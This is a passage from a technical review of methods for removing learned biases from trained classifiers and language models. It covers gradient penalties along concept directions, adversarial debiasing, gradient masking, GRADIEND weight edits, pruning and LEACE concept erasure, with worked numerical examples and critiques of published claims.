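RR-ClArC's largest slowdown on each network is on CelebA, where epochs are short anyway. For the VGG-16, an epoch went from 40 seconds to 66.

The strength λ is harder to interpret than in *Right for the Right Reasons*, because doubling the length of h quadruples the penalty. On CelebA the best value was 5 × 10⁸ for the VGG-16 and the ResNet-18, and 5 × 10¹¹ for the EfficientNet-B0. Gupta and colleagues instead penalise the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV, which doesn't depend on the length of either. (They use the gradient of the loss, and the consequences are discussed below.) Dreyer and colleagues tried squares, absolute values and cosines on a VGG-16 and found that none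 was clearly best.

### Which outputs to differentiate

A classifier usually has one raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. RR-ClArC therefore needs a rule for combining several outputs into one sensitivity. Dreyer and colleagues use a vector m with one entry per class:

penalty = (∇ₐ[m · f̃(a(x))] · h)²

Setting every entry of m to 1 penalises the gradient of the sum of the logits, which may have no effect. For example, if a two-class network has logits (s, −s), their sum is zero for every input, so its gradient is also zero, however strongly s depends on the bias.

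Dreyer and colleagues instead draw each entry of m at random, +1 or −1, for every example. If the first logit has sensitivity r, the second has −r, and the four equally likely draws give

| Signs | Combined sensitivity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0 | 0 |
| +, − | 2r | 4r² |
| −, + | −2r | 4r² |
| −, − | 0 | 0 |

The average is 2r², the sum of the two classes' squared sensitivities. For any number of classes, the average is still the sum of the squared sensitivities, because the cross terms have random signs and average to zero. The expected penalty is therefore zero only if every logit has zero sensitivity along h.

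In an appendix, Dreyer and colleagues explain that they use random signs because a bias can raise the output for one class and lower it for another, and these contributions cancel in a plain sum. They don't derive the average, but it follows from their formula. In their experiments, random signs improve only slightly on the plain sum, which is surprising if the plain sum can have no effect.

The architecture may explain this result. If the head is a single linear layer, as in the ResNet-18, the penalty on the sum has the same gradient for every class's weights, so a plain gradient step shifts all the logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged, however many classes there are. But the comparison used a VGG-16, whose head has two hidden layers before the logits, so the penalty can also reduce those layers' response to the bias. The choice of signs should therefore matter more for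 a network like the ResNet-18, which was not part of the appendix's comparison.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradient of the loss. A prediction can therefore be independent of the bias despite large logit gradients, or depend on it despite a small gradient for one class.

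Random signs avoid this but are stricter than necessary. If no logit changes along h, the differences between logits, which determine the prediction, don't change either. But the penalty also removes harmless shifts common to all logits, which restricts the network but doesn't in itself reduce accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues also tried the summed log-probabilities of *Right for the Right Reasons*, which common shifts don't affect. This gave better accuracy on clean X-rays of hands but failed to remove the bias on everyday photographs, and penalising the logits was more stable overall.

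### Correcting one class

Sometimes a cue is misleading for one class and useful for another. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to half of the training photographs of tench, a kind of fish, in the ImageNet photograph collection. A timestamp shouldn't affect whether the network recognises a tench, but related features help it recognise a digital clock or a scoreboard. To correct only the tench class, they set its entry in m to 1 and all the others to 0.

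They then picked the 20 classes whose logits rose most when a timestamp appeared and measured accuracy on clean photographs of those classes. In the VGG-16, correcting the tench class alone left accuracy almost unchanged, while two older methods that work on the activations lowered it noticeably. One adds the bias direction to every example during fine-tuning, so that the direction stops being informative, and the other removes the direction when the network is in use. Neither can be limited to one class, because all the classes share the activations. Applying RR-ClArC to every class lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the benefit comes from correcting only the selected class.

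The one-class penalty has a loophole, which follows from the argument about common shifts. Let t be 1 if there is a timestamp and 0 if there isn't, and consider two classes with these logits:

tench = 3t, other = 0

The penalty on the tench class is 9 (times λ). Now subtract 3t from both:

tench = 0, other = −3t

The penalty is zero, and every probability is the same as before. A timestamp still favours "tench", because it counts against everything else.

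Fine-tuning could drift towards this solution. The penalty flattens the tench logit's response to timestamps, but using timestamps still reduces the training loss, and the network can keep using them by lowering the other logits. The penalty doesn't discourage this, and accuracy on clean photographs of clocks can't reveal it. A developer who corrects one class should therefore add the cue to photographs of other things and check whether the probability of that class rises.

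### The two stages of GMBM

Dwivedi and colleagues call their method Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM). It is meant for networks with several biases at once. Stage one, in which the head receives the main activations a plus the encoders' cue vectors b₁ and b₂, has the loss

L₁ = task loss on (a + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂) + 0.2 × (the encoders' own losses)

Every weight is trainable at this stage, in the main network and in the encoders.

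*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) explains why deliberately adding the bias helps in its own, very similar method. In ordinary training on strongly biased data, a network soon gets the bias-aligned examples right by using the cue. A few bias-conflicting examples then push it away from the cue, the loss on the many bias-aligned examples rises sharply, and the next steps push it back. If the head receives the cue from a separate encoder, the bias-aligned examples stay correct and contribute almost nothing to the updates. The main network can then learn from the bias-conflicting examples without being pushed back towards the cue.

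GMBM differs from BAdd mainly in weighting the vectors by α before adding them, and the difference is small in practice. On digits with two colour cues, the average cosines between the activations and the cues were 0.60 and 0.70 at the strongest bias, which give weights of about 0.48 and 0.52. Dwivedi and colleagues also report accuracies for stage one alone that match, to the decimal, those for BAdd in their main paper on all three datasets, so these may be the same runs under two names.

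Stage two removes the cues from the head's input and fine-tunes with a penalty:

L₂ = task loss on a + 0.01 × Σⱼ (∇ₐL_task · lⱼ)²

Here lⱼ is the residual vector, the part of bⱼ perpendicular to the example's activations. The encoders still run because the penalty needs their vectors, but their weights are frozen, while the whole main network remains trainable. RR-ClArC, by contrast, freezes the feature extractor so that the bias direction stays valid. In GMBM the activations can change while the encoders keep giving the same vectors, so any match between the two can be lost.

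Only stage two repairs a trained network. For stage one, a developer with a finished classifier would have to retrain it on data labelled for every cue. Skipping stage one and training the encoders separately would remove the shared head, the only thing that relates the encoders' vectors to the main activations. Stage one also appears to account for most of the improvement. On the most strongly biased digits, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 69.5% after stage one and to 74.6% after both stages.

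For faces, Dwivedi and colleagues describe 20 epochs of training and 10 of fine-tuning, but their list of settings gives 6 and 3. The main network and the encoders are all ResNet-18s, so with two cues, stage one trains three networks at once.

### Is the invariance provable?

Dwivedi and colleagues write that the stage-two penalty enforces "provable invariance" to all known biases. They offer two propositions, but both concern stage one, and neither holds up.

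The first proposition is that adding the cues reverses the gradient along each bias vector, so that training pushes the activations away from the bias. This is false with a single cue, because its weight α is then always 1 and the head receives a + b. The gradient with respect to a therefore equals the gradient with respect to a + b, with no change of sign.

The second concludes that, at the optimal solution, the activations are on average perpendicular to every bias vector. Its proof assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero there, then derives an equation in which the overlap between a and b is multiplied by that gradient, so the equation is true whatever the overlap is.

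The measurements don't support the conclusion either. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the cosines as near zero by the end of stage one, but their averages over training are between 0.48 and 0.70 on the digits, with very little variation. They also grouped images by colour and found that the average similarity between groups was the same after stage one as after ordinary training. They conclude from this that stage one mainly affects the classification layer, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that it separates the features.

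That leaves the penalty itself. RR-ClArC differentiates the logits, but GMBM differentiates the loss. For a two-class network with score s, probability p and true label y (1 or 0), the relation between the two is

∇ₐL_task = (p − y) ∇ₐs

When the network is confidently right, p − y is close to zero and so is the gradient of the loss, no matter what the score depends on.

The following calculation applies the published formulas to an invented head. Suppose there are two features, a core feature that should matter and a bias feature that shouldn't, with weights 1 and 3:

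s = 1 × core + 3 × bias

For an example with features (1, 1) and true label 1, the score is 4 and the probability is 0.982. The gradient of the score along the bias axis is 3, and its square is 9. The gradient of the loss along the same axis is (0.982 − 1) × 3, or about −0.054, and its square is about 0.003. But if the bias feature flips to −1, the score drops to −2, the probability falls to 0.119, and the decision reverses. This head is therefore almost perfectly invariant by the measure that GMBM penalises, even though the bias feature controls its decision.

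The table compares the published choices on the original example and the flipped one. The true label is 1 for both. The values in the first three rows are measured along the bias axis.

| Squared gradient | Features (1, 1) | Features (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score, as in RR-ClArC | 9 | 9 |
| Summed log-probabilities, as in Right for the Right Reasons | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Loss | 0.003 | 7.0 |
| Loss along the residual vector, as in GMBM | 0.0003 | 3.1 |

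After multiplication by 0.01, the GMBM penalty on the first example is about 0.000003, while the task loss is 0.018. The penalty shrinks further as the network becomes more confident. Doubling both weights makes the head twice as sensitive to the bias, but reduces the squared loss gradient along the bias axis from 0.003 to 0.000004. Training can therefore reduce the penalty on such examples by making the network more confident, without reducing its reliance on the bias.

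The right-hand column gives the best argument for GMBM. The flipped example is bias-conflicting, the network gets it wrong, and the squared loss gradient is about 2,400 times as large. Even if only 1% of the examples are like this, they contribute about 96% of the total penalty along the bias axis. The penalty then comes mostly from examples of the people whom the bias harms, which may be what a developer wants.

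Some evidence suggests that real networks behave this way. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) measured gradients on coloured digits and found them larger for bias-conflicting examples. The difference disappeared when the task was to name the colour, which networks learn without relying on the digit. The paper took gradients with respect to the weights, but for the last layer these contain the same factor, p − y.

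The defence fails once the network has memorised its bias-conflicting examples. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) describes how, during ordinary training, the network soon fits these examples individually because there are few of them, and their total contribution to the gradient falls below that of the bias-aligned ones. Sagawa and colleagues' standard hair classifier ended up in this state, with almost no training errors even in its worst group. For such a network, the loss gradient would be small on nearly every training image, so penalising it would have very little effect. Stage two begins after a full round of training, when memorisation is most likely, although stage one might leave the network with less to memorise.

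### When the residual disappears

The residual vector creates a separate problem. If an example's activations lie exactly along the bias vector, so that a = cb for some number c, then the component of b along a is b itself, and subtracting it leaves l = b − b = 0. The penalty is then zero whatever the weights of the head are. This too is a derivation from the published formula. It describes an extreme case, an image for which the activations encode only the bias, but that is when a penalty is most needed.

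The penalty weakens gradually as the bias grows. If the cosine between a and b is c, the residual keeps a share 1 − c² of the squared length of b. As the bias in the digits increased from 90% to 99%, the average cosine for one of the colours rose from 0.58 to 0.70, so this share fell from about 66% to 51%. Dwivedi and colleagues subtract the overlap to protect legitimate information in a, but this also protects any bias that a has already absorbed.

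Stage two seems to change the features. The average similarity between digits of different colours rose from 0.67 to 0.77 at the strongest bias, which suggests that colour had less influence on the activations. But the experiment had no control run with the same fine-tuning and no penalty, so the rise may come partly from training the network on its own activations again.

Differentiating the score instead of the loss would be an easy change, and it would remove the dependence on confidence. The cosine that Gupta and colleagues use would also remove it, at least for two classes. In the worked example the cosine is 0.95 for both sets of features, because p − y changes the gradient's length but not its angle. However, raising the core weight from 1 to 30 lowers the cosine to 0.10, even though the score still responds to the bias as much as before. That may be acceptable, because the bias could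 then no longer reverse this decision. Penalising the score's derivative along a fixed direction is more direct, but even a derivative of zero doesn't rule out a large effect when the feature changes by more than a tiny amount.

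## Changing which weights are updated

A gradient penalty changes the loss, and ordinary training then determines the weight updates. Other methods change the updates directly. Most of them don't require a bias direction, so they avoid the errors in estimating one, but they need examples labelled for the attribute or pairs of examples that differ only in it.

### Gradient projection

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained two models against each other. The predictor does the main task, and the adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If even a very good adversary can do no better than chance, the output is independent of the attribute. Giving the adversary the true label as well changes the goal to equalized odds, because the output then helps the adversary only if it contains information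 about the attribute that the label doesn't.

Each model has its own loss, and both losses have a gradient with respect to the predictor's weights. Call the task gradient g and the adversary's gradient v. Ordinary training steps against g. Zhang and colleagues replace g with

g − (g·v / |v|²) v − αv

The middle term, the gradient projection, removes the part of g that lies along v. The last term pushes the weights towards a higher loss for the adversary, with strength α.

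Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) and α = 1. A step against g would lower the task loss, but partly by making the attribute easier to predict, so the adversary's loss would fall too. The projection removes (3, 0) from g and leaves (0, 1). Subtracting αv then gives (−1, 1). Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so with step size η they change by (η, −η). For a small step, the adversary's loss rises by about η, as intended, but the task loss also rises, by about 3η − η = 2η. The task loss would fall if α were below 1/3.

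Gradient reversal is simpler and usually uses an adversary that reads the activations instead of the output. It flips the sign of the adversary's gradient and adds it to g, with no projection. In the example this gives g − v = (2, 1), and a step against that gradient lowers the adversary's loss by 2η, which helps the adversary. A reversal strength of 4 would give (−1, 1), the same update as before. In general, projection is equivalent to gradient reversal with strength α + g·v/|v|², recomputed at every step.

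The reset can also be counterproductive. If g is (−3, 1), ordinary training already raises the adversary's loss, but the projection removes that part of g too. The update is again (−1, 1). Plain reversal would give (−4, 1), which is better for the task and raises the adversary's loss more.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the projection means that the predictor never moves in a direction that helps the adversary. This is true of a small, plain gradient step against the current adversary. But their experiments used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, so an update that starts perpendicular to v may not stay that way.

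*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to gradient reversal, that increasing the adversary's loss doesn't really remove information. For example, an adversary that is wrong about everyone's gender has a very high loss, but reversing its answers would reveal everyone's gender. Training the adversary further should correct this if it learns quickly enough, but a new probe may still recover what the original adversary missed, as Elazar and Goldberg found with text.

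An invented dataset from Zhang and colleagues shows how adversarial debiasing differs from a gradient penalty. The model has two inputs: the protected attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u, which is on average 1 higher when r is 1. Ordinary training gave a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r, while adversarial training gave 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the difference in u between the groups, so the score has the same distribution in both. The model needs r to do this. A gradient penalty on r would push its weight to zero, and the score would still be higher on average when r is 1 because u is higher.

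They also tested the method on census records, with a logistic regression that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for women and men became almost equal:

| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Others labelled high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

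The gap between men and women in missed high earners closed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. It missed almost as many high-earning women as before. This is a success by the standard of equalized odds, though probably not the kind most people have in mind.

The training also needed careful tuning. At first the models often ended up closer to independence than to equalized odds, so Zhang and colleagues increased α and shrank the step size as training went on. Their model was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and they trained it from scratch, so the experiment provides little evidence about repairing a finished network.

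### Corrective gradients from matched pairs

An adversary has to learn how the output reveals the attribute. Developers can provide that information more directly with pairs of examples that differ in the attribute and as little else as possible. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) made such pairs for CelebA by prompting an image-editing model to change a person's apparent gender while keeping the identity and hair colour.

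For each image, the method multiplies every activation by its weights in the final layer to get that activation's contribution to each class. The corrective loss is the average distance between the contributions for the two images in a pair. Another term keeps examples of different classes at least a set distance apart. Without it, the network could reduce the loss to zero by producing the same contributions for every image.

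Each round of training takes one step to reduce the corrective loss, then one to reduce the task loss. If the network gives different answers for the two images in too many pairs, the method shrinks the task gradient to a fixed fraction of the corrective gradient's length. For example, if the corrective gradient is (−1, 0), the task gradient is (3, 1) and the fraction is 0.1, the task gradient shrinks to about (0.09, 0.03). The corrective step then raises the first weight by η, and the task step lowers it by only 0.09η. As long as the fraction is below 1 and the steps are small, the task step can't undo the correction. This method restricts the length of the task gradient, unlike that of Zhang and colleagues, which restricts its direction.

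The task on CelebA was again hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7% with 1,208 pairs, or 0.7% of the training set, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Worst-group accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. GroupDRO, an older method that trains on the worst group's loss and needs a group label for every example, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%.

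The method did much better on a version of Waterbirds whose training images included no bias-conflicting examples. With 124 pairs, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative tested. A bird can be pasted onto a new background without changing the bird, but editing a face to change its apparent gender tends to change the hairstyle too. Surner and colleagues think this partly explains the weaker result on CelebA. They applied the correction throughout training and did not test it on a network that was already biased.

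### Scaling each weight's gradient

SWiFT starts from a trained network. During fine-tuning, it multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask value between 0 and 1.

To find the mask, Yan and colleagues use a small external dataset in which the groups are equally large and have the same mix of labels. They compute two functions on it: the prediction loss and a measure of bias. A weight's importance for each is the square of that function's gradient with respect to the weight, so a weight is important if a small change in it would change the function a lot. After rescaling both kinds of importance to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, they set

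mask = tanh(bias importance / prediction importance)

The tanh function turns a ratio of any size into a number below 1. Some invented weights show how this works:

| Bias importance | Prediction importance | Mask value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The mask gives fairly weak protection to weights that the task needs. A weight that matters equally for bias and prediction keeps 76% of its gradient, and one that matters little for either can keep almost all of it, because the mask depends only on the ratio of the two importances. An earlier version of the method used an all-or-nothing mask, but that required searching for the right threshold and froze many weights that could have helped.

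The mask never reverses the sign of a gradient, so which way a weight moves depends on the loss:

L = β × prediction loss + (1 − β) × bias measure

The bias measure is a smooth substitute for equalized odds. For people with a positive label, it averages the log-probability that the network gives to the positive class within each group and takes the absolute difference between the groups. It does the same for people with a negative label and adds the two differences.

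The difference in average log-probability between groups can diverge from the difference in error rates that it stands in for. Suppose a network gives every healthy woman a 0.1% probability of disease and every healthy man 0.01%. It classifies all of them correctly, but their average log-probabilities of disease differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. The network would be trained to remove this difference even though it affects no decision.

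Fine-tuning has two stages. The first freezes the head, scales the feature extractor's gradients with the mask, and uses a small β, so that reducing bias takes priority. The second freezes the feature extractor and uses a β close to 1 while the head adapts to the changed features.

Before this second stage, Yan and colleagues zero every weight in the head whose mask value is at or above the head's average. They do this because a head on top of well-trained features converges quickly, often before its weights have moved far, and would keep relying on the old features. In the toy hair classifier, the collar weight would start from 0 instead of climbing from −3. The groups in the external data are balanced, so training on it should also push the weight back down less than training on the original set would. Resetting the whole head would erase the useful hair weight too, and a few passes through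 a small dataset might not restore it.

Each stage runs for a tenth as many epochs as the original training. On skin photographs and chest X-rays, SWiFT usually narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Learning a reusable weight change

SWiFT has to compute a new gradient at every step, whereas Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, learn a single weight change for a language model and add it once. They start with sentences in which a first name determines a hidden pronoun. For a sentence about Alice, they compute the gradient of the loss with "she" as the right answer, then with "he", and subtract the second from the first. Any part common to both gradients, such as the part that makes the model expect a pronoun there, cancels out.

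A very small network then learns to predict this difference, D, from the gradient for the correct pronoun, G. Everything has to pass through one number, z, which Drechsel and Herbold call the feature neuron:

z = tanh(w·G + b)

D ≈ z × d + c

Here w, d and c are vectors with one entry for every weight in the language model, so a model with 3 billion weights requires about 9 billion extra numbers. After training, z is close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other. It is usually near 0 for words unrelated to gender, which were not part of the training. The same formula then provides the edit:

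new weights = old weights + α(z × d + c)

They try 15 values of z and 16 of α. The best edit is the one that keeps the model's language ability high and makes male and female pronouns about equally likely without making both rare.

In BERT, a good edit exists at z = 0, where only c has any effect. Adding a gradient to the weights raises the corresponding loss, so adding D for a sentence about Alice makes "she" less likely and "he" more likely, and adding D for a sentence about a man does the opposite. The edit works at z = 0 because c captures what these changes have in common, a weaker link between names and pronouns, while d shifts all the pronouns towards one gender. Expecting "she" after "Alice" is hardly a stereotype, though, so separate tests are needed to show whether the edit reduces stereotyping.

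Drechsel and Herbold ran those tests on seven models: four from the BERT family, GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA with 3 billion weights. StereoSet measures whether a model prefers stereotyped completions to anti-stereotyped ones, and SEAT measures whether its sentence representations associate, for example, female terms with stereotyped ones. The table gives each method's average rank for gender, scaled so that higher means less bias. The last column gives the change in StereoSet's language score, in percentage points. INLP is a concept erasure method that repeatedly removes directions that a linear classifier can use to predict gender.

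| Method | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP together | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.39 |
| INLP | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 |
| GRADIEND | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.73 |
| GRADIEND, made female-biased | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.75 |
| GRADIEND, made male-biased | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Untouched models | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0 |

GRADIEND alone ranked best among the methods that change only the weights, and GRADIEND combined with INLP ranked best overall. The ranks don't measure how much bias each method removed.

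The results for the deliberately biased models are harder to explain. Averaged over both tests, the male-biased version ranked 0.32 and the female-biased version 0.36, both well above the untouched models at 0.17. Perhaps the edits reduce stereotypes whichever pronoun they favour, or perhaps almost any disturbance of the gender features improves the rank. Either way, a better rank on these tests is weak evidence that a model treats men and women more equally.

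The edits worked less well for race and religion. An edit along the Asian–White axis improved the StereoSet rank from 0.24 to 0.79, but the SEAT rank dropped from 0.64 to 0.36 and the language score fell by 5.45 points. Drechsel and Herbold suggest this is because the training data is noisier ("Christian" may be a first name and "white" a colour) and each edit covers only two groups.

### Follow-ups to GRADIEND

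*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) tested how specific such edits are, using the German word for "the", whose form depends on grammatical gender and case. Edits learned for one combination of gender and case often affected others, even though the training data included examples showing that those others should not change. The study concerns grammar, but an edit aimed at one protected attribute could plausibly affect others in the same way.

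The models were often so confident of the right article that its gradient was close to zero, so they also had to change the encoder's input to the gradient for a wrong article. GMBM's penalty has the same weakness on confident examples.

*The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) describes a software release that reduces the computing resources needed. In one example, it keeps a tenth of the weights before training and a hundredth of those afterwards. The package can also compare features. In a multilingual BERT, the feature for "Muslim" was associated with those for "Asian" and "Black" and with negative sentiment. The comparison had no control features, so Drechsel and Herbold treat this as a hypothesis.

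The feature neuron may be unnecessary. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared it with a plain average of the gradient differences on ten language models and 15 tasks. The average changed the models' predictions about as well or better. The paper also compared directions built from gradients with directions built from activations, as in a signal-CAV. Activations were best for detecting a feature. For changing the output, a direction averaged from activation gradients was about twice as effective as one averaged from activations, provided the layer was well chosen.

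The comparison somewhat favours gradients because it scores an edit by the change in a target word's probability, and the gradient of the word's loss is by definition the direction in which that probability changes fastest. It includes no bias benchmark, so it doesn't show that a plain average would reduce stereotyping as well as GRADIEND does.

### Cutting weights instead of changing them

If a biased network has already learned the features it should use, it may be enough to remove the others. Nahon and colleagues attach an extra number, called a gate, to every weight or neuron in the feature extractor. A gate that ends up negative removes its weight or neuron, and a positive one leaves it as it was. Training adjusts only the gates. The loss is

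L = task loss + γ × I(attribute, guess)

An auxiliary head produces the guess by predicting the attribute from the activations. I is the mutual information between the guess and the attribute, which is zero only if the two are unrelated. A head that was always wrong about gender would therefore have a high I, so using this measure avoids the problem with simply raising an adversary's loss.

Their method chooses the gates using a separate dataset without the bias, which developers rarely have. BISE, a successor from De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, uses the original biased training set and gives more weight to bias-conflicting examples. With ten digits and 99% of the examples bias-aligned, each bias-conflicting example counts 891 times as much as a bias-aligned one. The table shows BISE's accuracy in per cent on test data without the correlation, except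 for the comments, where it shows worst-group accuracy:

| Task | Original network | After cutting | After cutting and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 99% aligned | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Coloured digits, 99.7% aligned | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Hair colour in CelebA | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| Corrupted photographs, 95% aligned | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| Corrupted photographs, 99% aligned | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 |
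| Toxic comments | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

The CelebA result is impressive because BISE removed about two-thirds of the network's parameters and left the rest unchanged. On the coloured digits, removing the filters with the smallest weights, a common way to shrink a network, never improved on the original network's accuracy, so the choice of what to remove matters.

It is less clear that the mutual information term matters. On the digits with 99% alignment, reweighting the examples without that term gave 96.0%, the term without reweighting gave 91.1%, and both together gave 96.1%. The term mostly made the networks smaller. On the toxic comments, using a validation set to choose among candidate masks raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 80.4%.

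The choice of data can matter a lot, as the results on the corrupted photographs show. With 99.5% of the training examples bias-aligned, BISE left accuracy at about 22%, while the older method, which uses unbiased data, raised it from 20.5% to 51.6% by cutting only about 7% of the weights. The older method's gates seem to depend on features that ordinary training has already produced. When Nahon and colleagues applied the method to digit networks stopped partway through their first epoch, it found no useful subnetwork. After ten epochs, it raised accuracy from about 17% to 46%. This is some evidence against the objection that choosing among millions of weights with the help of unbiased data is just another form of training.

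On CelebA, their method raised accuracy from 80.4% to 87.1%, while the auxiliary head's accuracy on gender fell from 72.2% to 50.0%, which is chance. The results were worse on digits with two colour cues. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 35.9% when both colours were misleading, but fell from 100% to 34.6% when both were helpful. The network had largely stopped relying on the colours, but it now misread almost two-thirds of these digits. On the same task, BISE kept accuracy at 100% when both colours were helpful, but raised it only from 5.2% to 7.7% when both were misleading.

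## What the mathematics guarantees and rules out

If a gradient penalty worked perfectly, the output's derivative along the bias direction would be zero on every training image. Whether a collar would still affect the output depends mainly on the function computed by the network's head.

### From a zero slope to a whole collar

A linear head computes each logit as w·a + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. If the activations move a distance t along the bias direction h, the logit becomes

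w·(a + th) + c = (w·a + c) + t(w·h)

The sensitivity is w·h. If it is zero for every class, the last term disappears and the output stays the same however far the activations move along h. This guarantee holds only if the feature extractor is fixed and h matches the shift a collar causes. If the true shift is h + e, a collar still changes the logit by w·e.

Few heads are exactly linear. A linear head has the same sensitivity for every image, so its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Dreyer and colleagues measured a score of 0.21 for the untouched ResNet-18 on the hair task, even though it has only one fully connected layer after its convolutions. The likely reason is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between the last convolution and the final layer. The linear result therefore holds only approximately for this network.

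For a nonlinear head, a zero slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the point where somebody measured it. Suppose the output is sigmoid(20b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and b is 1 with a collar and −1 without:

| b | Output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 |

This output depends only on the collar, yet its squared derivative is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at both b = −1 and b = 1. The output changes by 1 between those points, which is the average slope times the distance (0.5 × 2). Almost all of that change occurs near b = 0, where there may be no photographs.

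RR-ClArC avoids this problem because it penalises the logit, 20b, whose slope is 20 everywhere. But hidden layers can flatten a logit too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Its slope at x = 2 is zero, although f(2) differs from f(0) by 1. Two ReLUs are enough to build a step that is flat at both ends. The flattening can also be partial. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a curve that rises by 0.993 and ends with a slope of 0.034.

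Flat regions also occur in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixel values of photographs from zero up to their true levels and recorded the output of Inception, a large image classifier. For most photographs, the output levelled off at about 20% of full brightness, even where the final score was well below 1, so squashing scores into probabilities probably doesn't fully explain the flatness. The experiment varied brightness rather than a bias direction, and it used a network trained without a gradient penalty. A penalty could make such flat regions more common, since training can reduce the penalty by flattening the output around the training images while keeping the step between them.

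Dreyer and colleagues accurately say that their penalty discourages changes in the output when the activations move slightly along the bias direction. The "provable invariance" that Dwivedi and colleagues attribute to their penalty would require small slopes along the whole path over which a cue can move the activations, not just at the training images.

A developer can test the larger change directly by adding all of h to the activations and comparing the outputs. Training could penalise the squared difference, (f̃(a + h) − f̃(a))², instead of the squared slope. This would avoid differentiating a gradient and would cover the whole step, but only for the training images and for shifts of about that size.

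### Proxies outside the penalised direction

Even with a linear head, the guarantee covers only one direction, h. A layer with 512 activations has 511 other directions perpendicular to h, and a beard or make-up may shift the activations along any of them. If a beard shifts the activations by v, the logit changes by w·v. Setting w·h to zero doesn't constrain w·v unless v lies along h.

Training may also compensate for a suppressed cue by relying more on another. Suppose men are coded as 1 and women as −1, and a collar activation and a beard activation each equal this value plus independent noise of variance 1. The training label is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A linear head fitted by least squares gives both activations a weight of −1/3, and the average output differs by 1.33 between women and men. If a penalty then forces the collar weight to zero, the best beard weight becomes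 −1/2 and the difference falls to 1, so removing one of two equally good proxies reduces the dependence on gender by only a quarter.

Dwivedi and colleagues note that suppressing one shortcut can amplify another, a problem known in earlier work as a "Whac-A-Mole" dilemma. They therefore penalise several directions at once. The penalty covers only those directions and their combinations, so a developer still has to know about every proxy.

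If gender itself is the labelled feature, there is no need to list its proxies. The signal-CAV is then the average activation vector for men minus the average for women. If a linear head has no slope along this vector, men and women get the same average logit, whatever mix of collars, beards and make-up produced the difference. The head can still use individual cues. It could keep a large negative weight on collars and offset it with a positive weight on beards, in which case the correction would not help a man with a collar and no beard.

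### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure can extend the equal averages from one linear head to every linear head. Activations satisfy linear guardedness for an attribute if no linear predictor can use them to predict the attribute better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the usual logarithmic loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when every group has the same average activation vector.

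Half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss at the group's average activations. If men and women have the same average activations, the predictor gives the same output at both averages, so its average loss can't be lower than if it always guessed that output.

Many transformations equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance:

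r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − ā)

Here ā is the average activation vector. The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling and rotating them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that varies with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activations. For a yes-or-no attribute, this removes a single direction.

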